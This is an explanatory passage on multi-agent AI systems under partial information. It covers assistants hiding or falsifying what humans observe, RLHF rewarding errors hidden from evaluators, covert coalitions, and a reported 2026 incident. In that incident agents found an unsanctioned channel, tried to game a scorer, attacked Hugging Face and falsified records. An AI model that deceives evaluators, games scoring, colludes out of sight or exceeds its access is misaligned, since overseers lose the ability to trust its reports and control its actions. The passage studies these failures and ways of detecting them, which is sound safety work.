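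Someone with the first signal could therefore imitate the second without knowing the state. For example, if the machine's sensor is right with probability 0.8, reversing each reading with probability 0.2 produces a sensor that is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. No processing can turn the worse sensor back into the better one.

An assistant's action is observation-interfering if another action would affect the world and the immediate reward in the same way but give the human a strictly more informative signal. The definition concerns lost information rather than false impressions. An action that reversed every reading would not count, because someone who knew about the reversal could undo it.

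An assistant may have to interfere with what a human observes to communicate what it knows. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a human wants to install CUDA, software that lets programs use graphics processors. A list shows her which of the ten versions are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. The assistant can hide any set of versions from the list, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, and all of them interfere except hiding nothing. The human then picks a version, and the payoff is 1 if it is available and compatible.

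If the assistant hides nothing, the human picks a compatible version with a probability of only about 0.53. If it hides the incompatible versions, she always succeeds, even if she takes the list at face value. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant interferes. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is unnecessary if the assistant has no private information or can send all of it to the human. Their proof assumes that sending messages carries no penalty and that the human understands them, but they do not expect these assumptions always to hold in practice.

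### Single actions and whole policies

The CUDA example seems to contradict the standard result that, for a single decision-maker, free information never makes the best attainable outcome worse. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by also defining interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could follow another rule that affects the world in the same way but gives the human more information, including what she can infer from the rule itself.

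Hiding one version of CUDA removes information if the human doesn't know why the assistant hid it. But if she knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can also learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible. The assistant's policy then does not interfere with her observations, although its individual actions do. Emmons and colleagues prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere.

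Inaction can also be interference under this definition. Suppose an assistant knows that a door is locked and could show this to the human by trying the handle. Trying it would leave the world unchanged but give her more information, so a policy of not trying it interferes.

### Why interference need not be deception

The machine example shows how important it is to know the assistant's policy. Suppose the machine started in good condition and has just run for one step, and its human operator has one sensor. An assistant sees the sensor reading before she does and can blank her display.

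| Assistant's policy | What the human sees | Probability that the machine is broken |
|---|---|---|
| shows every reading | alarm | 0.31 |
| | clear | 0.03 |
| blanks alarms only | blank | 0.31 |
| | clear | 0.03 |
| blanks every reading | blank | 0.10 |

If the human knows the policy, these are also her beliefs. They are calibrated, which means the machine is broken in 31% of the cases where she assigns that a probability of 0.31. Blanking only the alarms does not reduce her information. Blanking everything leaves her less certain, but her belief of 0.10 is still correct on average.

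Emmons and colleagues prove this in general for a human who knows the game and the assistant's policy, since she then faces an ordinary POMDP, as described earlier. The result also holds if she is unsure of the policy but has calibrated beliefs about which one the assistant follows. Because interference makes her less certain without making her beliefs systematically wrong, Emmons and colleagues do not call it deception.

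However, the proof shows only what she could work out. If the assistant blanks alarms and she thinks the display fails at random, she will estimate the probability of a fault at 0.10 when it is 0.31. Few people know their assistant's policy, so the same action could easily mislead them.

### Two other reasons to interfere

An assistant may also interfere to learn the human's preferences. Suppose she chooses one of two computers for a job, and the assistant will later choose a computer for her. She cares most about whether a computer has graphics processors, which neither of these does, and a little about the brand of its ordinary processor. If she sees that neither has graphics processors, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about her main preference.

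The assistant can instead make one of them look like a graphics computer and watch what she chooses. In Emmons and colleagues' example, the right brand is worth 1 now and the right type of computer is worth 10 later. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the honest display yields 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and the false one yields 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

This is much closer to what people usually call deception, because the human sees an option that does not exist. She could make it unnecessary by agreeing on a code with the assistant, such as picking the first computer if she prefers graphics processors, but then she would have to ignore which computer she wants now. Two-way messaging also removes the incentive, though Emmons and colleagues note that asking about every decision could become cumbersome.

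Human error gives the assistant another reason to interfere. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value). A higher β means fewer mistakes. In their example, a human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a full manual that gives the exact values or a summary that identifies only the better setting.

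With β = 1, a human who reads the summary compares 4 with 0 and chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an expected payoff of 3.93. A human who reads the manual almost never errs when the better setting is worth 7, but she errs 27% of the time when it is worth only 1. Her expected payoff is 3.86, so the assistant should show the human the summary.

Emmons and colleagues attribute the result to the manual being harder to understand, but their model does not include the manual's length. The summary helps only because it keeps the human from learning that the stakes are sometimes low. The effect also depends on β. With β = 0.5, the manual is better, at 3.71 compared with 3.52 for the summary. Their theorem holds for every β because one can rescale the example's payoffs to suit.

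### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game to measure the trade-off between communicating and destroying information. Each of five products is worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, while the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant hides between zero and four products, starting with those it expects to be worst, and the human then chooses from the rest by the Boltzmann rule. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

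When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left her only one. When she chose more reliably, hiding too many products wasted her knowledge. If the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff, but hiding products became more useful as the assistant knew more.

For a human who always picks the visible product with the highest first number, the expected payoffs can be calculated exactly:

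| Second numbers the assistant sees | Hides 0 | Hides 1 | Hides 2 | Hides 3 | Hides 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| two | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| all five | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

An assistant that knows two of the numbers should hide one product, but this adds only about 0.02 to the payoff. An assistant that knows all five should hide two or three. Hiding products is much less effective than telling the human all five numbers, which would give a payoff of about 1.48 if the assistant could do it.

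### Learning from human feedback

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare examples of an assistant's behaviour, and the training rewards whatever they are predicted to prefer. If the evaluators see only part of what happened, the training can reward behaviour that merely looks good to them. Leon Lang and colleagues analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) and identified two risks:

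- *Deceptive inflation*: the assistant makes its work look better than it is.
- *Overjustification*: the assistant gives up some real value to make good work more visible.

Suppose an assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. By default, a failure produces an error message and a success produces no message. The payoff is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure the user notices, and −1 for a failure the user doesn't notice. The assistant can also hide error messages, or print a full log, which reduces the payoff by 0.1. An evaluator who sees no message assigns probability b to a success and 1 − b to an unnoticed failure.

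| Behaviour | True value | Evaluator's estimate if b = 0.9 | Evaluator's estimate if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Hides errors | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Prints a full log | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A trusting evaluator (b = 0.9) rewards the assistant for hiding errors (deceptive inflation). A suspicious evaluator (b = 0.3) rewards it for printing a log whose drawbacks outweigh its value (overjustification). Neither evaluator ranks the default first, although it is actually the best option.

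Both evaluators use the same b whatever the assistant does. But b should be 1 under the default behaviour, where the absence of a message proves success, and 0.5 if the assistant hides errors. An evaluator who knew the policy and adjusted b would estimate all three values correctly. This is difficult during training, because the policy keeps changing in response to the evaluator's feedback.

In assistance games, the assistant has a reason to reveal errors, because its reward depends on what actually happens. In Emmons and colleagues' example, an installation again succeeds half the time, but a setting has switched off all messages. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without messages, she should not run it, because its expected value is −0.5. The optimal assistant switches the messages back on, which raises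 the expected payoff from 0 to 0.5.

A later proposal models the evaluator's beliefs and uses that model to interpret the feedback. In the installation example, an evaluator with b = 0.9 estimates the value of a silent result as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the developer knows b and the value of a success, which is 1, it can solve for the value of an unnoticed failure and get −1. The assistant would then learn not to hide errors.

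The correction is sensitive to mistakes in the belief model. If the developer thinks b is 0.8, the same calculation gives an unnoticed failure a value of 0, so hiding errors seems harmless. If the developer thinks b is 0.95, the value is −3. The developer also needs other feedback to learn what a success is worth, because many combinations of values could produce the same rating for a silent result.

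### How much depends on the assumptions

Asking a person takes time. If each question in the File Deletion game carries a penalty of c, always waiting is worth 1 − c, while waiting only with modern code is worth 7/4 − c/2, so the penalty strengthens the case for acting without asking. It can also overturn the original off-switch result. In the example with payoffs of 4 and −5, the assistant should act at once if the penalty for asking is more than 2.

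Repeated interaction can reduce the assistant's need to ask. In the File Deletion game, the assistant can infer the human's version number from her answer about modern code, because she refuses on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0. If the same task comes up again on the same computer, the assistant already knows everything relevant and loses nothing by deciding alone. Garber and colleagues' model ends after one decision, so it doesn't cover this case, but Emmons and colleagues' theorems allow many steps.

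Optimal play is a demanding assumption in general. Garber and colleagues prove that even in their one-step game, deciding whether some pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete. But their main examples don't depend on a sophisticated human. In both versions of the File Deletion game, the human's policy in the optimal pair is the one she would choose if she ignored that the assistant had asked.

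The assumption of shared payoffs matters most for safety, because an assistant with a different goal could also run code without asking or remove options from a list, and the human might be unable to infer its reasons from the action alone. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers make interference visible and let users override it. In the CUDA example, the assistant could show every available version and mark the incompatible ones. The human would get the same help and could check the assistant's claims.

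## Language-model agents with private information

Suppose two language-model agents now look after the machine. Each is a program that repeatedly sends text to a large language model and carries out the reply. The text contains the agent's instructions, its own sensor readings and any notes it has kept. The agents vote through a software tool, and both can open a page that shows whether the machine has halted.

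This system is still a POSG, so the earlier results hold provided that the designer has correctly described what each agent can read and the agents act on that information as the analysis assumes. Both conditions are harder to check here than for a sensor with a known error rate.

### Fitting the model to the system

*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing the security of such systems, uses a closely related model. The context c is random, and agent i receives only its own part of it, oᵢ(c). The agent's policy πᵢ(xᵢ | oᵢ(c)) gives the probabilities of its decisions xᵢ, and the team tries to maximize the expected value of an objective F(x; c). In the meeting-scheduling task, for example, oᵢ(c) includes the times that one participant prefers, and x is the finished timetable. Before deciding, the agents exchange messages on boards, each of which has its own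 list of members.

The main parts of a POSG correspond to parts of the software as follows:

| In the POSG | In a system of language-model agents |
|---|---|
| World state | files, databases and running programs, including everything the agents have stored |
| State hidden from the other agents | an agent's instructions, private notes, reasoning and passwords |
| Information state | the text an agent has received and produced, as far as the program keeps it |
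| Public and group observations | messages on shared boards, entries in shared logs |
| Observation function | access rights, message routes, and the rules for what goes into each prompt |
| Actions | messages and tool calls, limited by the agent's permissions |
| Policy | the language model together with the program that calls it |

A board with a fixed membership resembles the group observations in the extended FOSG, except that agents often have to call a tool to read it. An agent that posts an alarm therefore cannot be sure that its partner has seen it. Everyone may know who has access without knowing who has read the message, in which case the message is not public in the sense used here.

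The fit is also poor because, as Hao and colleagues point out, these agents act by producing text and so have an open-ended set of possible actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, so no coordinator could list a prescription for each message an agent might receive.

Nobody can write down the policies of language-model agents. Engineers can have every parameter of a language model and still be unable to work out from them what it will do. They can give it the same text many times and count how often each reply occurs, but this estimates the policy at only one information state.

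A POSG also fixes the set of agents at the start, but some systems create new agents while they run. A modeller can allow for this by including inactive agents from the beginning, but must then guess how many there could be.

The designer's list of channels may be incomplete. Any storage that one agent can change and another can read is a channel, whatever its intended purpose. The true observation function depends on what the software allows, which can differ from what the design document describes.

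### When interaction is the cause

In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that individually safe agents can fail together. In one of their examples, truthful reports lead a group to a false belief. In another, honest agents pass on an attacker's text until it reaches an agent with the authority to act on it. The machine's two level-1 agents, each relying on the other to vote stop, also failed together.

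These examples show that such failures are possible, not how common they are. Yang and colleagues also warn that a failure in a group of agents may have nothing to do with their interaction. They distinguish four cases, mostly by what happens when researchers remove the relevant connection between the agents:

| Without the connection | Type of effect |
|---|---|
| the failure stays much the same | inherited |
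| the failure is still possible, but less likely or less harmful | amplified by interaction |
| the failure disappears | caused by the combination |
| the question no longer makes sense, as with collusion | inherently multi-agent |

In the last case, a useful comparison must keep the connection and change something else. The experiments below differ in how well they make these comparisons.

### Do agents pool what each of them knows?

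In a hidden-profile task, the facts that all group members have favour a wrong answer, while the facts that would correct it are spread among individual members. Social psychologists have used such tasks with people since the 1980s. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapted them for language models.

In one task, four agents must choose whether to evacuate people to a hill, a town or a city. All four have the same seven facts, which make the hill look worst. Each also has one fact of its own:

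- The river is just below the bridge to the city.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together count against the city and the other two against the town, so the right choice is the hill. The agents discuss the decision over several rounds, but nobody tells them that they have different facts.

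Li and colleagues built 65 tasks, most of them written by GPT-4.1, and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with ten sessions per task. On average, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups with the facts divided among their members chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, and discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's accuracy.

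The tasks are designed to mislead, so 30.1% does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary teamwork. People also find them hard. On three of the tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap for human groups and about a third for GPT-4.1.

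To find out why the groups failed, Li and colleagues changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| Communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| an extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| two rounds for exchanging facts and objections, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| every agent's facts posted at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

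The agents used the facts well when they had all of them. Their main problem was failing to share the facts with each other. Agents built on stronger models sometimes remarked that a fact was new to them and asked for others, while those built on weaker models agreed on an answer before the missing facts had been shared.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% with ordinary discussion on the full set of tasks but only 17.3% on these 18. Fifteen of the 18 were a random sample, and chance would rarely produce a difference this large. However, the scores above 90% with all facts posted are close to what single agents achieve with full information, which supports the explanation.

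Telling the agents to share everything was much less effective than posting their facts automatically. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 46.7% with this instruction and 36.7% when the prompt explained that the agents had different information. Automatic posting works like the fixed protocol in Nayyar and colleagues' model, while with an instruction, whether an agent shares depends on its policy.

Larger groups also tended to do worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one with seven, although Li and colleagues tested each of the larger group sizes on only five tasks. The newest models they tested were GPT-5 variants and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026.

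### Do agents keep other people's secrets?

Agents that fail to volunteer a useful fact may still disclose a private one when another agent asks. In *Terrarium*, Nakamura and colleagues tested an agent that had received personal information from another agent and had been instructed not to reveal such information. A third agent, instructed to obtain the information, questioned it and succeeded. A language model acting as judge rated the answers 100% accurate.

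The tested model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and the study covered only the GPT-4.1 family. It also included no comparison in which a person asked the same questions. If the agent would also have told a person, the leak is what Yang and colleagues call an inherited effect. It would still be a privacy failure, but not evidence that agents are especially bad at keeping secrets from one another.

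The agent could have kept this secret because it was in the agent's own text, unlike the word in Hangman, which a model without private memory never records. A designer who needs a stronger guarantee than an instruction to be discreet can withhold the data from any agent that does not need it. Withholding data changes the observation function, while the instruction changes only the policy.

The team's performance may not reveal such problems. In the meeting-scheduling task, the average score was 81.8 out of 100 without an adversary and 81.7 when one agent worked against the others, with a reported spread of about 9 points. Nakamura and colleagues state that one adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system, but a difference of 0.1 points does not support this, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the effect was weak.

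### Do some agents form a team within the team?

Two agents can also share a goal that they hide from the rest. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, describe such an agent's objective as

F_λ(x) = (1 − λ) · Fₙ(x) + λ · F_c(x),

where Fₙ is the team's official objective and F_c is that of the smaller group, or coalition. A loyal agent has λ = 0, and one that cares only about the coalition has λ = 1. Like the private goal of the machine's "output" type, λ is hidden from the other agents, but here several agents have the same one.

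In the main experiment, agents divide software tasks among themselves. Each agent knows its own skills and available hours, and the team loses points if two agents choose the same task. Two randomly chosen agents also had an extra channel that the others could not read, with no suggestion that they misuse it. Each run had a control with the same prompts and tasks but without the extra channel.

The evaluation covered both the agents' actions and their messages. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition's. GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

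| Result compared with no private channel | Channel only | Channel and instructions to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude from this that most models tend to collude without being told to. The first column is weak evidence for that. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise by chance for about half of the models, and for at least 11 of the 19 about a third of the time.

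Their own statistical tests support this. Across the models, the average collusion rating rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no increase. The advantage rose significantly in additional runs with GPT-4.1-mini, but they chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, and they describe the result as exploratory.

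Even the change in the messages is hard to interpret. In one example from the private channel, an agent tells another which task it wants and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which is what a cooperative agent should do. The extra channel also gave the pair more opportunities to coordinate. Researchers could separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication by comparing the private channel with an equally large one that everyone can read.

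The experiments with explicit instructions are better evidence of what a coalition could do. In a simulated hospital network, some coalitions included the agent that distributes supplies. When these coalitions were told to favour themselves covertly, the team's overall result stayed about as good as without a coalition, so an overseer who looked only at that result would have missed them. Nakamura and colleagues recommend closer monitoring of agents that control shared resources. They also found that auditing the private channel and independently checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion.

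The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was one of six models tested in all three simulated workplaces, and its coalitions consistently had a low advantage.

### Detecting a private code by its effects

Auditing a channel may not help if two agents have agreed on a code that makes their messages look ordinary. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) therefore examines how the recipient responds. If a message's wording carries a code, rewording the message should change what the intended partner does but make no difference to an agent that does not know the code.

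The test uses records of past runs:

1. Take a prompt that the suspected partner received, including the message.
2. Make a second version in which another model has reworded the message without changing its meaning.
3. Give both versions to the partner's model several times and compare how often it chooses each action.
4. Repeat this with an outsider, which is a fresh copy of the same model without the partner's private instructions and notes.
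5. Subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

The size of a change is the total variation distance, TV(p, q) = ½ Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|, where p and q are the probabilities of each action before and after rewording. If an agent votes to stop the machine 90% of the time after the original message and 20% after the reworded one, the distance is ½ (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. If the outsider votes to stop it 30% of the time in both cases, its distance is 0, so the two distances differ by 0.7. Denamganaï also subtracts the variation expected from randomness in the replies alone.

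He tried the test in simulated markets of three sellers and three buyers, running ten markets for each condition. All agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the messages and judged whether there was collusion. It saw either the suspected sender's messages alone or those of all sellers.

| Condition | Partner's change minus outsider's (95% interval) | Flagged from sender's messages | Flagged from all messages |
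|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated plans | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and private code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The response test identified the condition with the code, which the message readers could not do. However, the high number of flags without collusion depends partly on how collusion is defined. Sellers in those markets openly discussed minimum prices, which many people would consider collusion even if no pair had a secret agreement.

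The result shows that the test can detect a code an agent follows. It does not show that agents invent such codes, because Denamganaï gave the partner the code and used a script to write the sender's messages. The test cannot detect collusion through shared incentives alone, or codes that depend on a message's meaning rather than its wording. The agents did not know about the test, and an agent that recognised a replay could respond differently.

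In this experiment, the partner's prompt contained the code, so an auditor with the full prompt could have read it there. The test is more useful when the auditor can replay private material but not interpret it. If the agents had learned the code in training, a fresh copy of the same model could use it too, and the difference between partner and outsider would shrink. Denamganaï suggests also using an outsider from another developer.

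Even so, the method partly avoids the problem that nobody can write down these agents' policies, because the auditor only needs to sample the policy at particular information states and see which changes in the text affect its output.

### The July 2026 incident

These experiments used channels the researchers had set up. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be completely isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

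The agents communicated through an internal service from which they could install software. The service did not separate its users' activity, so some information one agent left there was visible to others. In POSG terms, the world state had a shared component that the evaluators had left out, and the observation function gave agents access to it. This component was public to the agents but not to their operator, who did not know about it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening.

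About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

Sharing information did not make the agents' beliefs accurate, because the scoring rule was hidden from all of them. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the answers their tasks required, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have passed without most of their later work.

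### What follows if isolation fails

If agents are isolated, each has its own part of the world, and the model separates into independent factors:

P(s′, o | s, a) = Πᵢ Pᵢ(s′ᵢ, oᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

An evaluator can then study one agent at a time. A shared board invalidates this formula and several conclusions that depend on it.

When agents are isolated, a rare discovery stays rare. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to cheat. If they are isolated, an average of 1.2 agents find it. If they share a board, there is a 70% chance that at least one does, and then all 1,200 can use it. The average number of agents that know how to cheat rises to about 840.

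When agents work together, a test may also no longer measure what one agent can do. METR found that the agents reached some milestones together that they could not have reached alone. A high score could therefore overstate an individual agent's ability, and a safety assessment of single agents could miss some of what the group can do.

Correlated results also reduce statistical confidence. If the results of any two agents have a correlation of only 0.1, a test with 1,200 agents estimates their average success rate about as precisely as a test with ten independent agents.

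Claims about secrecy and oversight become unreliable too. A secret that one agent learns may reach all the others, and an auditor who reads one agent's record may not see why it acted as it did. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the main board. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined, so what it observed depended partly on the agents' own actions.

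METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of this material because there was too much for people to read. METR caught several mistakes in that analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception, since agents based on the same model had taken part in the incident. Messages and records directly support METR's main findings, but its account of the agents' reasoning is less certain.

An unlisted channel can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on what the agents want and what they share. For example, if the machine's two agents could post their readings on a board that the designer had not listed, the chance of running a broken machine at the last vote would fall from 10% to 3.6%, although the designer's calculation would still be wrong.

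### Testing whether agents are isolated

One way to test isolation is to list everything that one agent can change and another can read, based on the permissions in the running system. The list should include services that aren't meant for communication. It can still miss a channel that nobody recognises as one.

In a complementary test based on the definition of non-interference, evaluators put a unique, harmless piece of text in one agent's environment and check whether it appears in any other agent's observations. If it never appears in 300 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the probability of a transfer is below 1% under the same conditions.

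Test conditions matter because agents may look for a channel only when they have a reason to. In the July incident, the agents that looked for one usually had impossible tasks, so a test with solvable tasks might have found nothing. The number of agents also matters. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, a trial with 100 agents has a 1% chance of producing one, while a run with 20,000 agents has an 86% chance.

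Evaluators can also run some agents one at a time, with no others using the same services, and compare their results with those from the group. Yang and colleagues recommend this comparison to test whether an effect depends on interaction. A large difference would suggest a hidden connection, although competition for computing resources could also cause the difference.

After an incident, outside investigators need enough access to repeat such comparisons. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR asks for, including the ability to run the models in similar situations, complete records, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. Those searches could help show whether the behaviour was new. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards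 since at least May 2026.

Designers can also avoid relying on isolation by showing that no sequence of actions by any of the agents can lead to a hazard. This result holds whatever the agents tell one another, because it does not depend on what each agent knows. But an unlisted channel may carry passwords or programs as well as facts, and these can give an agent actions that the model does not include. The analysis therefore has to cover everything the agents could do with one another's permissions.
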